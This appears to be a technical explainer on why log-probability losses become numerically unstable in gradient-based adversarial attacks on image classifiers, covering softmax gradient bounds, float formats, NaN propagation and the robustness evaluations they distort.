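# Numerical instability of log-probability losses in gradient-based adversarial attacks

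## What is an attack loss, and why is it usually a log-probability?

An adversarial attack on a classifier changes an input slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Most strong attacks use gradients: they compute a number called the attack loss from the classifier's output, calculate how the loss changes with each part of the input, adjust the input accordingly, and repeat. The loss is usually the logarithm of a probability p, which falls without bound as p approaches zero. If the computer has already rounded p to zero, log p has no finite value. A numerical error in the loss can therefore make the attack fail, and a vulnerable model can then appear robust.

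### From scores to a loss

A classifier here is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an input x and returns one raw score for each of K classes. For an image, x is a long list of pixel intensities, typically scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The raw scores z_1, …, z_K are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

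p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In exact arithmetic, every p_i lies strictly between 0 and 1, the p_i add up to 1, and they rank the classes in the same order as the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the p_i unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

The cross-entropy loss of a label y is −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm. Take three classes with logits 5, 2 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The loss is 0.055 if the true label is the class with logit 5, and 5.055 if it is the class with logit 0. The two losses differ by 5, which is also the difference between the two logits.

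*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) derives the loss from maximum likelihood, the statistical principle of choosing the model weights that make the observed labels most probable. For independent examples, the likelihood is a product of probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Ting notes that one reason for taking the logarithm is numerical. A thousand probabilities of 0.1 multiply to 10^−1000, which is too small for any common number format, while their logarithms add up to about −2,303. The logarithm was therefore introduced partly to prevent the kind of numerical problem it causes in attacks. Ting also notes that the penalty for a severe mistake grows without bound. This mostly helps training, because it concentrates the correction on the worst errors.

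### The budget, and what counts as robust

Attacks work within a perturbation budget ε, which limits the size of the change δ to an image. Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace the image with another one. The most common choice is an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel value separately, so no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, a usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.031, or about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of image files.

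Changes this small can still have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear score. If the input has n entries and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.1, a budget of ε = 0.031 raises the score by about 9.5, far more than the gap between the logits in the example above.

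Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. It therefore depends on both the model and the attack. It can only overstate the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget, and it does so more when the attack is weaker.

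### Which way the loss should go

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it raises the cross-entropy of the true label, −log p_y, which is equivalent to lowering p_y. A targeted attack succeeds only with one chosen wrong label t, so it lowers −log p_t, which is equivalent to raising p_t. Papers use different sign conventions for the same attack. For example, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) maximises a loss in both cases, so its targeted loss is the cross-entropy of t with a minus sign in front.

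Untargeted and targeted attacks encounter small probabilities at different stages. An untargeted attack tries to make p_y small, and on a confident model it starts with p_y close to 1 and a loss close to 0. A targeted attack starts with a small p_t and tries to increase it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the iterative least-likely class method, which targets the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. The aim is to force a dramatic mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, where an untargeted attack might only confuse two breeds of sled dog. This choice of target also means that the attack starts at the steepest, most extreme end of the logarithm.

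### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. Write L for the attack loss and ∇ₓL for its gradient with respect to the input, which is a list with one number per pixel giving the rate at which L changes when that pixel changes. For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

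x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(k), y)) ]

Each step runs the model forward on the current image x(k) to get the logits and the loss. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the network to get the gradient, with the model's weights held fixed. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and each pixel moves by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. A targeted attack uses the loss of t and subtracts the step. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the step tens or hundreds of times. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

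If the loss were linear near the current image, the best step under an ℓ∞ limit would be to move every pixel as far as the limit allows in whichever direction helps, regardless of how much each pixel helps. This is why the step uses the sign of the gradient.

For numerical stability this has a large consequence. A gradient entry of 40 and one of 3 × 10^−12 produce the same movement. Someone could multiply the loss by a thousand, or divide it by a billion, and the attack would take the same steps, provided the computer still held the gradient as something other than zero. A merely huge or tiny gradient is therefore no problem for a sign step. The damage comes from a short list of faults:

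- An entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel where it is. If all the entries are zero, the attack stands still.
- An undefined entry gives no direction, and if it gets into the image it will usually spoil every later computation as well.
- An entry whose sign rounding has flipped moves its pixel the wrong way.

An infinite gradient entry is harmless in itself, since its sign is still +1 or −1. But infinities often lead to undefined values, because the backward pass can multiply them by zero.

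Attacks that use the raw gradient are more exposed to very small gradients than attacks that use only its sign. The fast gradient value method, another variant in the survey by Wiyatno and colleagues, steps along the gradient itself, so with a step size of 1, a gradient entry of 10^−9 moves its pixel by only 10^−9. The early L-BFGS attack, named after its optimiser, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the cross-entropy of the target label, so the size of the loss gradient determines how much the cross-entropy counts against the length penalty. PGD with an ℓ2 budget is an intermediate case because it commonly divides the gradient by its length, which removes the overall scale but keeps the proportions between pixels. If the gradient's length is zero, this step divides zero by zero.

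### Why attackers borrowed the training loss

An attacker wants to raise the classification error, which is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Gradient methods can't optimize this error directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and it jumps at the decision boundary. Training has the same problem and uses cross-entropy as a smooth substitute. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows that an attack can use the same loss as training, but adjust the input to raise it with the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to lower it with the data fixed. The attacker can therefore reuse existing code for the loss and its derivatives. Sharing a loss also suits adversarial training, in which the defender trains on attacked inputs, because the attacker then raises the same quantity that the defender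 lowers.

Convenience is a good reason to use this stand-in, but the argument from principle is weaker. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is a suitable stand-in for classification error only for the defender. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (with the logarithm in base 2, the loss is at least 1 for any mistake). A defender who lowers this bound therefore also limits the error, but an attacker may raise it while the error stays at zero.

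With K classes, the classifier is right if the true label's probability p_y is above 1/2, and wrong if p_y is below 1/K, because some other class must then be above 1/K. Between those values, the cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the classifier is right, and with many classes this range is wide. Robey and colleagues give an example with 1,000 classes that uses points near the two ends of the range. A true label with probability 0.0011 can still be the most likely class if the others share the rest almost evenly, so the classifier is right even though the loss is 6.8. If the true label has probability 0.4999 and one other class has 0.5001, the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.69. An attack that could reach both points and preferred the higher loss would choose the first, where the classifier is still right.

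*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a small example. The input has two entries, the logits are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), the true label is class 1, and the attack starts at (0, −1) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The starting logits are (1, 0, 0). The perturbation with the highest possible cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which changes the logits to (0.2, 0, 0) and lowers the true-class probability p_y to 0.38, but the model still predicts class 1. A perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57) gives logits of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model predicts class 3, even though p_y is slightly higher at 0.40. An attack that maximizes a loss built from logit differences finds this second perturbation.

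Neither example involves rounding. An attack on cross-entropy can miss an adversarial input even with exact arithmetic and a perfect optimiser, so a failed attack is not by itself evidence of a numerical fault. Still, lowering the probability of the right answer is sensible and often works in practice. When Croce and Hein wrote in 2020, PGD on cross-entropy was the most popular attack for cases where the attacker can see the whole model. They also named the cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size as two reasons why PGD can fail.

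### The numbers a computer can hold

Computers store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. The format covers a wide range but holds only finitely many values, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. A result that falls in a gap is rounded, normally to the nearest stored value, and the difference is the rounding error. A result too large for the format becomes infinity (overflow), and a non-zero result too small for it becomes zero (underflow). Operations with no sensible answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, return NaN ("not a number"), and almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives NaN again.

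Four formats matter for neural networks.

| Format | Bits | Largest finite value | Smallest normal value | Smallest positive value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 2^−10 ≈ 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 2^−7 ≈ 0.0078 |
| float32 | 32 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 2^−23 ≈ 1.2 × 10^−7 |
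| float64 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^−308 | 4.9 × 10^−324 | 2^−52 ≈ 2.2 × 10^−16 |

Subnormal numbers lie between the smallest positive value and the smallest normal one, and they lose significant digits as they shrink. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, advises keeping computed values out of that region, and some processors and software settings replace subnormals with zero. The study also notes that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can run convolutions on NVIDIA hardware in a format called TensorFloat-32. This format has the range of float32 but only the spacing of float16, so a model that stores all its numbers in float32 may still do some of its computation at lower precision.

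Limited range and limited spacing cause errors in different places. Softmax can exceed the range because exponentials grow quickly. Computed naively, exp(12) already overflows in float16 and exp(89) in float32. Spacing matters most for probabilities near 1, because floating-point numbers are packed more closely near zero. Float32 can represent a probability of 10^−9 accurately and gives the correct cross-entropy of about 20.7. But it rounds 1 − 10^−9 to 1, so the computed loss is 0 instead of 10^−9. Bfloat16 also rounds a probability of 0.999 to 1.

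## What happens to the exact gradient when the correct-class probability approaches zero?

In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy loss −log p_y grows without limit as the correct-class probability p_y approaches zero. But if p_y comes from softmax, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has a Euclidean norm of at most √2. This gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

### Two derivatives of one loss

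The derivative of −log p_y with respect to p_y is −1/p_y, which is −100 at p_y = 0.01 and −10^10 at p_y = 10^−10. People who say the gradient of a log loss explodes usually mean this derivative. But an attack changes the image, which changes the logits, which change p_y, so −1/p_y is only one factor in the gradient with respect to the image.

The next factor is the derivative of softmax. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, work it out with the quotient rule:

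∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y(1 − p_y)

∂p_y/∂z_i = −p_y p_i for i ≠ y

Both expressions contain p_y, so multiplying them by −1/p_y cancels it:

∂(−log p_y)/∂z_y = p_y − 1

∂(−log p_y)/∂z_i = p_i for i ≠ y

In vector form the gradient is p − e_y, where p is the vector of all K probabilities and e_y is the one-hot label vector, which has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere.

For the logits 5, 2 and 0 again, now with the third class as the true label, p_y is 0.00638 and 1/p_y is about 157. But the derivative of p_y with respect to z_y is only 0.00634. Multiplying this derivative by 1/p_y gives 0.994, and the full gradient is (0.947, 0.047, −0.994).

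Writing the loss without probabilities makes the reason clearer:

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second term always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, so when p_y is tiny, the loss is roughly the largest logit minus z_y. With ten classes, a loss of 1,000 requires a difference of at least 997. The loss grows almost linearly with this difference and diverges only if the difference becomes infinite.

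The gradient can't jump either. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits has a norm of at most 1/2 (You and Lee), so if the logits move by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most d/2.

### How long the gradient can get

The squared length of p − e_y is

(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{i≠y} p_i²

The wrong-class probabilities in the second term add up to 1 − p_y. Their sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives (1 − p_y)²/(K − 1). It is largest when one wrong class has all of the remaining probability, which gives (1 − p_y)². Hence

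(1 − p_y) · √(K/(K − 1)) ≤ ‖p − e_y‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y)

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves both bounds for language model training, where the classes are the vocabulary tokens. For attacks, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proves the same lower bound and a looser upper bound, √((1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)). The two upper bounds are equal at p_y = 0, but at p_y = 0.99 the looser one allows a gradient length of 0.10 and the tighter one only 0.014. With two classes, the tighter upper bound equals the lower bound, so the length is exactly √2 · (1 − p_y).

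For ten classes the values are:

| p_y | Loss, −log p_y | 1/p_y | 1 − p_y | Length of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0105 to 0.0141 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.04 to 1.40 |
| 10^−10 | 23.03 | 10^10 | 1 − 10^−10 | 1.05 to 1.41 |

Between the last two rows, 1/p_y grows a hundred-million-fold and the loss fivefold, while 1 − p_y grows by one per cent.

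The gradient changes far more as p_y approaches one. With two classes and a logit difference d in favour of the correct one, 1 − p_y equals 1/(1 + exp(d)), which is close to exp(−d) when d is large. It is 0.0067 at d = 5 and 2 × 10^−9 at d = 20. The loss is almost equal to 1 − p_y in this region, so the loss and its gradient both approach zero together.

### From the logits to the image

An attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. The chain rule gives it as

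∇ₓ(−log p_y) = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

where J is the logit Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. Croce and Hein write this product as a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, which rearranges to

∇ₓ(−log p_y) = (1 − p_y) · Σ_{i≠y} w_i (∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y), with w_i = p_i/(1 − p_y)

The weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Each term in the sum is the direction that raises one wrong class's logit fastest relative to the correct class's logit, and the most probable wrong classes get the most weight. The factor 1 − p_y in front of the sum affects only the gradient's length.

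The Jacobian J has no upper bound that holds for every network. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes all the logits and all the entries of J ten times larger without changing the predicted class. If a two-class model gives the wrong class a logit 2 higher than the true class, this scaling makes the input gradient about 11 times larger. The Jacobian contributes a factor of 10, and the rest comes from 1 − p_y rising from 0.88 to nearly 1. The logarithm contributes almost nothing, since the gradient of the plain logit difference would also become ten times larger. If the true class's logit is instead 2 higher, the same scaling cuts 1 − p_y from 0.12 to 2 × 10^−9, and the input gradient becomes almost six million times smaller despite the larger Jacobian.

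Yang and colleagues carry their bounds back through the network layer by layer, multiplying by the largest and smallest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. The upper bound holds wherever the derivatives exist. The lower bound assumes that no layer can shrink a gradient to zero, which they call "not restrictive". Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, violate this assumption because an inactive unit passes back no gradient. The input gradient can therefore be small even when p_y is close to zero, for reasons unrelated to the loss.

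Gradients measured while training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles had a length roughly proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the token, rather than to 1/p_y. These gradients were with respect to the model's weights, not its input, but backpropagation starts from the same vector p − e_y in both cases.

### When the explosion is real

Softmax is one way of dividing positive scores by their sum. Write p_y = s_y/S, where s_y is the score of the correct class and S is the sum of all the scores. Then

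∇(−log p_y) = −∇s_y/s_y + ∇S/S

For softmax, s_y is exp(z_y), which is its own derivative with respect to z_y. The slope therefore shrinks in proportion to the score, and the ratio ∇s_y/s_y stays bounded. If a score approaches zero but its slope does not, the ratio is unbounded. If the correct score is 0.001 and the others add up to 10, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct score is about −1,000. At a score of 10^−6, it is about −1,000,000.

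At least one published defence has this property. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020), Zhang, Tondi and colleagues attacked a classifier that gives each class a codeword of N entries, each +1 or −1. The network produces N logits, and the tanh function maps each to a value between −1 and 1. A class's score is the inner product of these values with its codeword, or zero if that product is negative. Its probability is its score divided by the sum of all the classes' scores. The designers wanted the classifier to be less confident near its decision boundaries, where softmax probabilities change abruptly.

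A class's score here is a sum of positive and negative terms, which can cancel to zero while the slope of each tanh is still well above zero. As the score approaches zero, the gradient of −log p_y with respect to the logits grows without limit. Once the inner product is negative, p_y is exactly zero, the loss is infinite and there is no gradient to follow, even in exact arithmetic.

This is worse for a targeted attack, which could start in that state because the codewords are orthogonal. If the network outputs the true class's codeword exactly, every other class, including the target, has a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the formula as a generalisation of softmax that reduces to softmax when each class has its own output. That is true only if the tanh is replaced by an exponential, which cancels the 1/p_y factor in the gradient.

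Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the code for this defence takes the logarithm of the scores, applies softmax, and then takes another logarithm for the cross-entropy. Softmax undoes the first logarithm, since exp(log s_k) = s_k, so the probabilities are again scores divided by their sum. The gradient with respect to the softmax inputs is still p − e_y, which is bounded, but those inputs are log s_k, whose derivative with respect to s_k is 1/s_k, which grows without bound as s_k approaches zero.

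The defence's designers had reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell below 20% when Tramèr and colleagues bypassed the extra logarithm and the squashing function before it, and replaced cross-entropy with a logit-margin loss. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each. They suspected the stacked logarithms, which they called "exceptionally numerically unstable", but they changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the 57% was due to the logarithms.

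If an ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of its members instead of using a single softmax, the gradient still stays bounded. The gradient with respect to one member's logits is that member's p − e_y multiplied by its share of the ensemble's total probability for the correct class, and that share is at most 1. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on a loss of this kind against a defence that combines three models, and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%.

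### Before and after the attack succeeds

For an ordinary softmax classifier, the factor 1 − p_y (or 1 − p_t, for a target label t) gives four cases:

| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, raises −log p_y | p_y is near 1 on a confident model, so the gradient is near zero | p_y falls towards 0, so the gradient approaches its greatest length |
| Targeted, lowers −log p_t | p_t is near 0, so the gradient is close to its greatest length | p_t rises towards 1, so the gradient vanishes |

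"Greatest length" here refers to the logit gradient, before the Jacobian comes in.

The vanishing gradient is a problem for an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, because the attack still needs that gradient. In exact arithmetic, a PGD attack that uses only the gradient's signs would still take the same steps, because the factor 1 − p_y does not change any signs. The attack stalls only in finite-precision arithmetic, where a tiny factor can round the gradient to zero.

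Changing the label in the loss restores the gradient's length. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) took the inputs on which an ordinary attack had failed and attacked them again with the second most likely class as the target, still counting any misclassification as a success. On a confident model, p_t for this target starts near 0, so the logit gradient is close to full length. If that class is also the only serious rival to the correct one, the direction is almost the same as before, ∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y. On a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, the change lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% at a budget of 4/255. Much of that gain probably came from avoiding rounding, since the direction should often have changed little, although the directions do differ when several classes compete.

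Once a targeted attack has succeeded, a vanishing gradient is usually harmless. It matters for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the image on one model hoping to fool another, and so wants to push the target class well beyond the point of success. *S⁴ST* (2024) writes out the input gradient for targeted attacks. The target's term is multiplied by p_t − 1 and the others by p_i, and all of these factors go to zero as p_t approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports the corresponding behaviour during an attack, where the target's lead over the other logits increases rapidly and then stalls.

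An attack can instead minimise −z_t, the negative of the target's logit. The derivative of this loss with respect to z_t is always −1, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) credits this constant gradient with better transfer in long runs, such as those of 300 iterations. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient ignores its size, so in exact arithmetic a smaller gradient alone can't stall it. The cause of a stall would have to be rounding, the gradient's direction or the limit on the perturbation.

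In a targeted attack, the logit gradient is strong when it is needed, before the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack's logit gradient is strongest after the attack has already succeeded, which at worst wastes some steps when attacking a single image.

### Which claims about exploding gradients are right?

Cross-entropy and its derivative with respect to the correct-class probability p_y are both unbounded as p_y approaches zero, but the gradient with respect to the logits remains bounded for any softmax classifier. The logit gradient tends to grow as p_y falls, but the factor 1 − p_y only doubles between p_y = 0.5 and p_y = 0.

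*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists the unbounded loss and the growing gradient as separate weaknesses of cross-entropy in attacks on segmentation models, and quotes the bound on the gradient. It also describes two competing losses as having "bounded gradients on misclassified pixels", but this is true of cross-entropy too. The two losses differ from cross-entropy because their gradients go to zero on badly misclassified pixels, where the gradient of cross-entropy is largest.

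Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a more influential claim in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They argued that cross-entropy did badly in their targeted attacks because its gradient is tiny at the clean image and then "increases at an exponential rate". They measured an average gradient of 2^−20 at the clean image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example.

That pattern doesn't fit −log p_t, whose logit gradient is near its maximum length at the clean image, where p_t is small, and about half that at the decision boundary. It does fit the cross-entropy of the correct class and the raw probability p_t, whose derivative with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t). A Jacobian that grew about a million times larger between the two images could also produce the pattern, but Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly between them, which makes such growth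 unlikely.

Their own comparison of losses points the same way. A loss that used the raw target probability succeeded on 55% of inputs in their average case. One that used the logarithm of the target probability succeeded on all of them, with a mean distortion of 3.58, against 3.47 for their preferred logit-margin loss. (The formula they print for it, −log(2p_t − 2), has no real value for any probability, so it is presumably a misprint for −log(2p_t).)

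## When does the computed gradient become infinite, undefined or exactly zero?

The logit gradient p − e_y stays bounded because a factor 1/p_y from the logarithm cancels a factor p_y from softmax. A program that computes softmax and the logarithm as separate steps computes 1/p_y before the cancellation, and in float32 this overflows once the correct class's logit is about 89 below the largest one. A program that computes log p_y directly from the logits never forms 1/p_y, so it avoids this overflow. In both programs, the gradient can still round to zero when the model is confident and correct, which is where an untargeted attack usually starts.

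### Two programs for one loss

The two-step program computes the softmax probabilities, stores them, and returns −log p_y. Its backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each stored probability. Call these derivatives u_i, so that u_y = −1/p_y and the others are zero. Libraries rarely build the full table of softmax derivatives, and instead get the gradient g_i on each logit from an equivalent formula:

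g_i = p_i · (u_i − Σ_j u_j p_j)

In exact arithmetic the sum equals −1, which gives the expected gradient of p_i for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one.

The fused program starts from log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponentials could overflow, so it first subtracts a constant m from every logit. Since exp(z_j) = exp(m) · exp(z_j − m), the factor exp(m) comes out of the sum, and the logarithm turns it into m:

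log Σ_j exp(z_j) = m + log Σ_j exp(z_j − m)

This is the log-sum-exp shift. With m set to the largest logit, the fused log-softmax is

log p_i = (z_i − m) − log Σ_j exp(z_j − m)

No exponential now exceeds 1, so none can overflow. The largest logit contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so the program never takes the logarithm of zero. Other terms may still underflow, but they are too small to affect the computed sum, which is at least 1. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, derive rounding-error bounds for both versions and conclude that the shifted formulas are about as accurate as the unshifted ones. In the backward pass, the fused program computes exp(log p_i) for every class and subtracts 1 from the correct class's value.

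*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) notes that practical softmax code already uses the shift to prevent overflow, so the two-step program normally includes it too. The shift does not prevent underflow, which *TwinTURBO* (2025) handles separately by keeping z_i − m outside the exponential when taking the logarithm. Classifiers with a single logit x and a sigmoid output can also overflow. Their loss for a positive example is log(1 + exp(−x)), which overflows when x is very negative, so the program should use −x there instead.

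### A gap of 95 in float32

In a two-class example, the correct class has logit 0 and the other has logit 95. The two-step program shifts the logits to −95 and 0, and their exponentials are 5.5 × 10^−42 and 1. The sum of the exponentials rounds to 1, so p_y is 5.5 × 10^−42. Float32 can hold this as a subnormal number, and the program correctly computes the loss as 95.

The backward pass then computes 1/p_y, which is 1.8 × 10^41. This is too large for float32, so u_y and the sum Σ_j u_j p_j both become −∞. For the wrong class, the formula gives 1 · (0 − (−∞)) = ∞. For the correct class, it contains −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. The layer below receives weighted sums of these two values, which are therefore also NaN. As a result, nearly the whole input gradient is undefined, although the printed loss looks reasonable.

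| Gap against the correct class | Two-step loss | Two-step gradient (correct, wrong) | Fused loss | Fused gradient (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | (−1, 1) | 80 | (−1, 1) |
| 95 | 95 | (NaN, ∞) | 95 | (−1, 1) |
| 110 | ∞ | (NaN, NaN) | 110 | (−1, 1) |

When the gap exceeds about 104, exp(−gap) is less than half the smallest positive float32 number, so p_y rounds to zero. The loss is then −log 0 = ∞, and the backward pass multiplies an infinite u_y by a zero p_y, which makes both entries NaN. On hardware that replaces subnormals with zero, this happens at a gap of 87.3, and the behaviour in the middle row does not occur.

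This fault mostly harms targeted attacks. An untargeted attack reaches such gaps only long after it has succeeded, and by then a well-written program has saved the adversarial image. But Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and noted that many return only the last image, even if an earlier one was better.

### What a NaN does to the attack

NaN is not positive, negative or zero, so what a sign function returns for it depends on the software. NumPy's sign function returns NaN, but one computed as (g > 0) − (g < 0) returns 0, because both comparisons are false when g is NaN.

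If the sign is NaN, the pixel becomes NaN too, and clipping to the budget usually leaves it that way. The next forward pass spreads the NaN through the network to the logits. Every later gradient is then NaN, so further steps cannot restore the image. Whether the evaluation counts the attack as a success depends on how the code checks for misclassification. NumPy's argmax returns the position of the first NaN, so an all-NaN output counts as class 0, and the evaluation records a success for every image whose true label is something else. This can lower the measured robust accuracy. A test that checks whether a wrong logit exceeds the correct one returns false and records a failure, which can raise the measured robust accuracy.

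If the sign is 0, the image does not change, so the next iteration computes the same NaN. The attack ends with its starting image and gives no error message.

Some attacks smooth their steps with momentum, a running total of past gradients. Once a NaN enters that total, it stays there. In an attack with an ℓ2 budget, one NaN entry makes the gradient's length NaN, and dividing by that length makes the update to every pixel NaN.

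A NaN can also arise without a logarithm. Shashank V, in *universal adversarial pertubation query issue*, tried to compute a single perturbation for many face images and found that all its values were NaN. The NaNs were traced to a projection step in DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary. DeepFool divides by the length of a difference between gradients, so gradients of zero would be enough to cause the NaNs.

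### Confident and correct

Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit is larger by d. The exact logit gradient is then −s for the correct class and +s for the wrong one, where s = 1 − p_y ≈ exp(−d). The program computes the wrong class's entry as that class's probability, a small number that floating-point formats store well, but it computes the correct class's entry as p_y − 1, a difference between two nearly equal numbers.

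At d = 20 the wrong class's probability is 2.1 × 10^−9, and p_y rounds to 1 in float32. Both programs therefore compute 1 − 1 = 0 for the correct class, which makes the logit gradient (0, 2.1 × 10^−9) instead of (−2.1 × 10^−9, 2.1 × 10^−9). A correctly rounded p_y becomes 1 when d reaches about 17.3. In ordinary softmax code this happens at 16.6, because the sum 1 + exp(−d) has already rounded to 1.

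If the gradient is missing the correct class's entry, the attack still changes the image, but possibly in the wrong direction. It raises the wrong class's logit regardless of what happens to the correct one. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 0.2 and the correct logit at a rate of 0.5. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the correct class's lead, but the missing entry makes the attack brighten it.

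At a much larger gap, the wrong class's exponential also underflows and the gradient is exactly zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) puts this threshold at about 16.64 in float16, 103.28 in float32 and 744.44 in float64, the gaps at which exp(−d) equals the smallest positive number in each format. Rounding to the nearest number raises the actual threshold by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is why the worked example had 104.

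Yu and Xu describe p_y reaching 1 and the gradient reaching zero at this same threshold. This is consistent with their formula, which multiplies each wrong class's probability by the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the largest logit, so the two logits' contributions survive or vanish together. In float32 code that computes p − e_y instead, the true class's entry is zero while the wrong class's entry is still nonzero for logit gaps from about 17 to about 104.

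The computed loss does not show which of these has happened. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained without regularisation, Lee and Chandrakasan found that many of the images on which an attack failed had a loss below 10^−8. A float32 program that takes an ordinary logarithm of the sum cannot return anything between 0 and about 1.2 × 10^−7, so those losses were probably exactly zero. A computed loss of zero can still have a nonzero gradient, although Lee and Chandrakasan reason that a zero loss gives a zero gradient. Some of their failed attacks may therefore have been following the surviving half of the gradient.

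More accurate arithmetic can recover what rounding removes. Blanchard and colleagues leave the largest term out of the sum and pass the remainder s to log1p, a library function that computes log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny. The loss at d = 20 is then 2.1 × 10^−9 instead of 0. They note that softmax code can safely compute 1 + s, because a tiny s barely affects the probabilities. However, an attack then subtracts 1 from p_y, and the true difference is the part that rounding removed. Adding up the wrong-class probabilities gives 1 − p_y without this subtraction.

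Another way is to use expm1, which computes exp(x) − 1 accurately when x is near zero. An answer on PyTorch's forum, *LogSoftmax vs Softmax*, mentions expm1 but expresses doubt that it helps with softmax, because softmax results are of order 1. The answer also distinguishes round-off, which begins near 10^−16 in float64, from underflow, which begins near 10^−324. However, the correct class's gradient entry, p_y − 1, is not of order 1, and applying expm1 to an accurate log p_y gives that entry.

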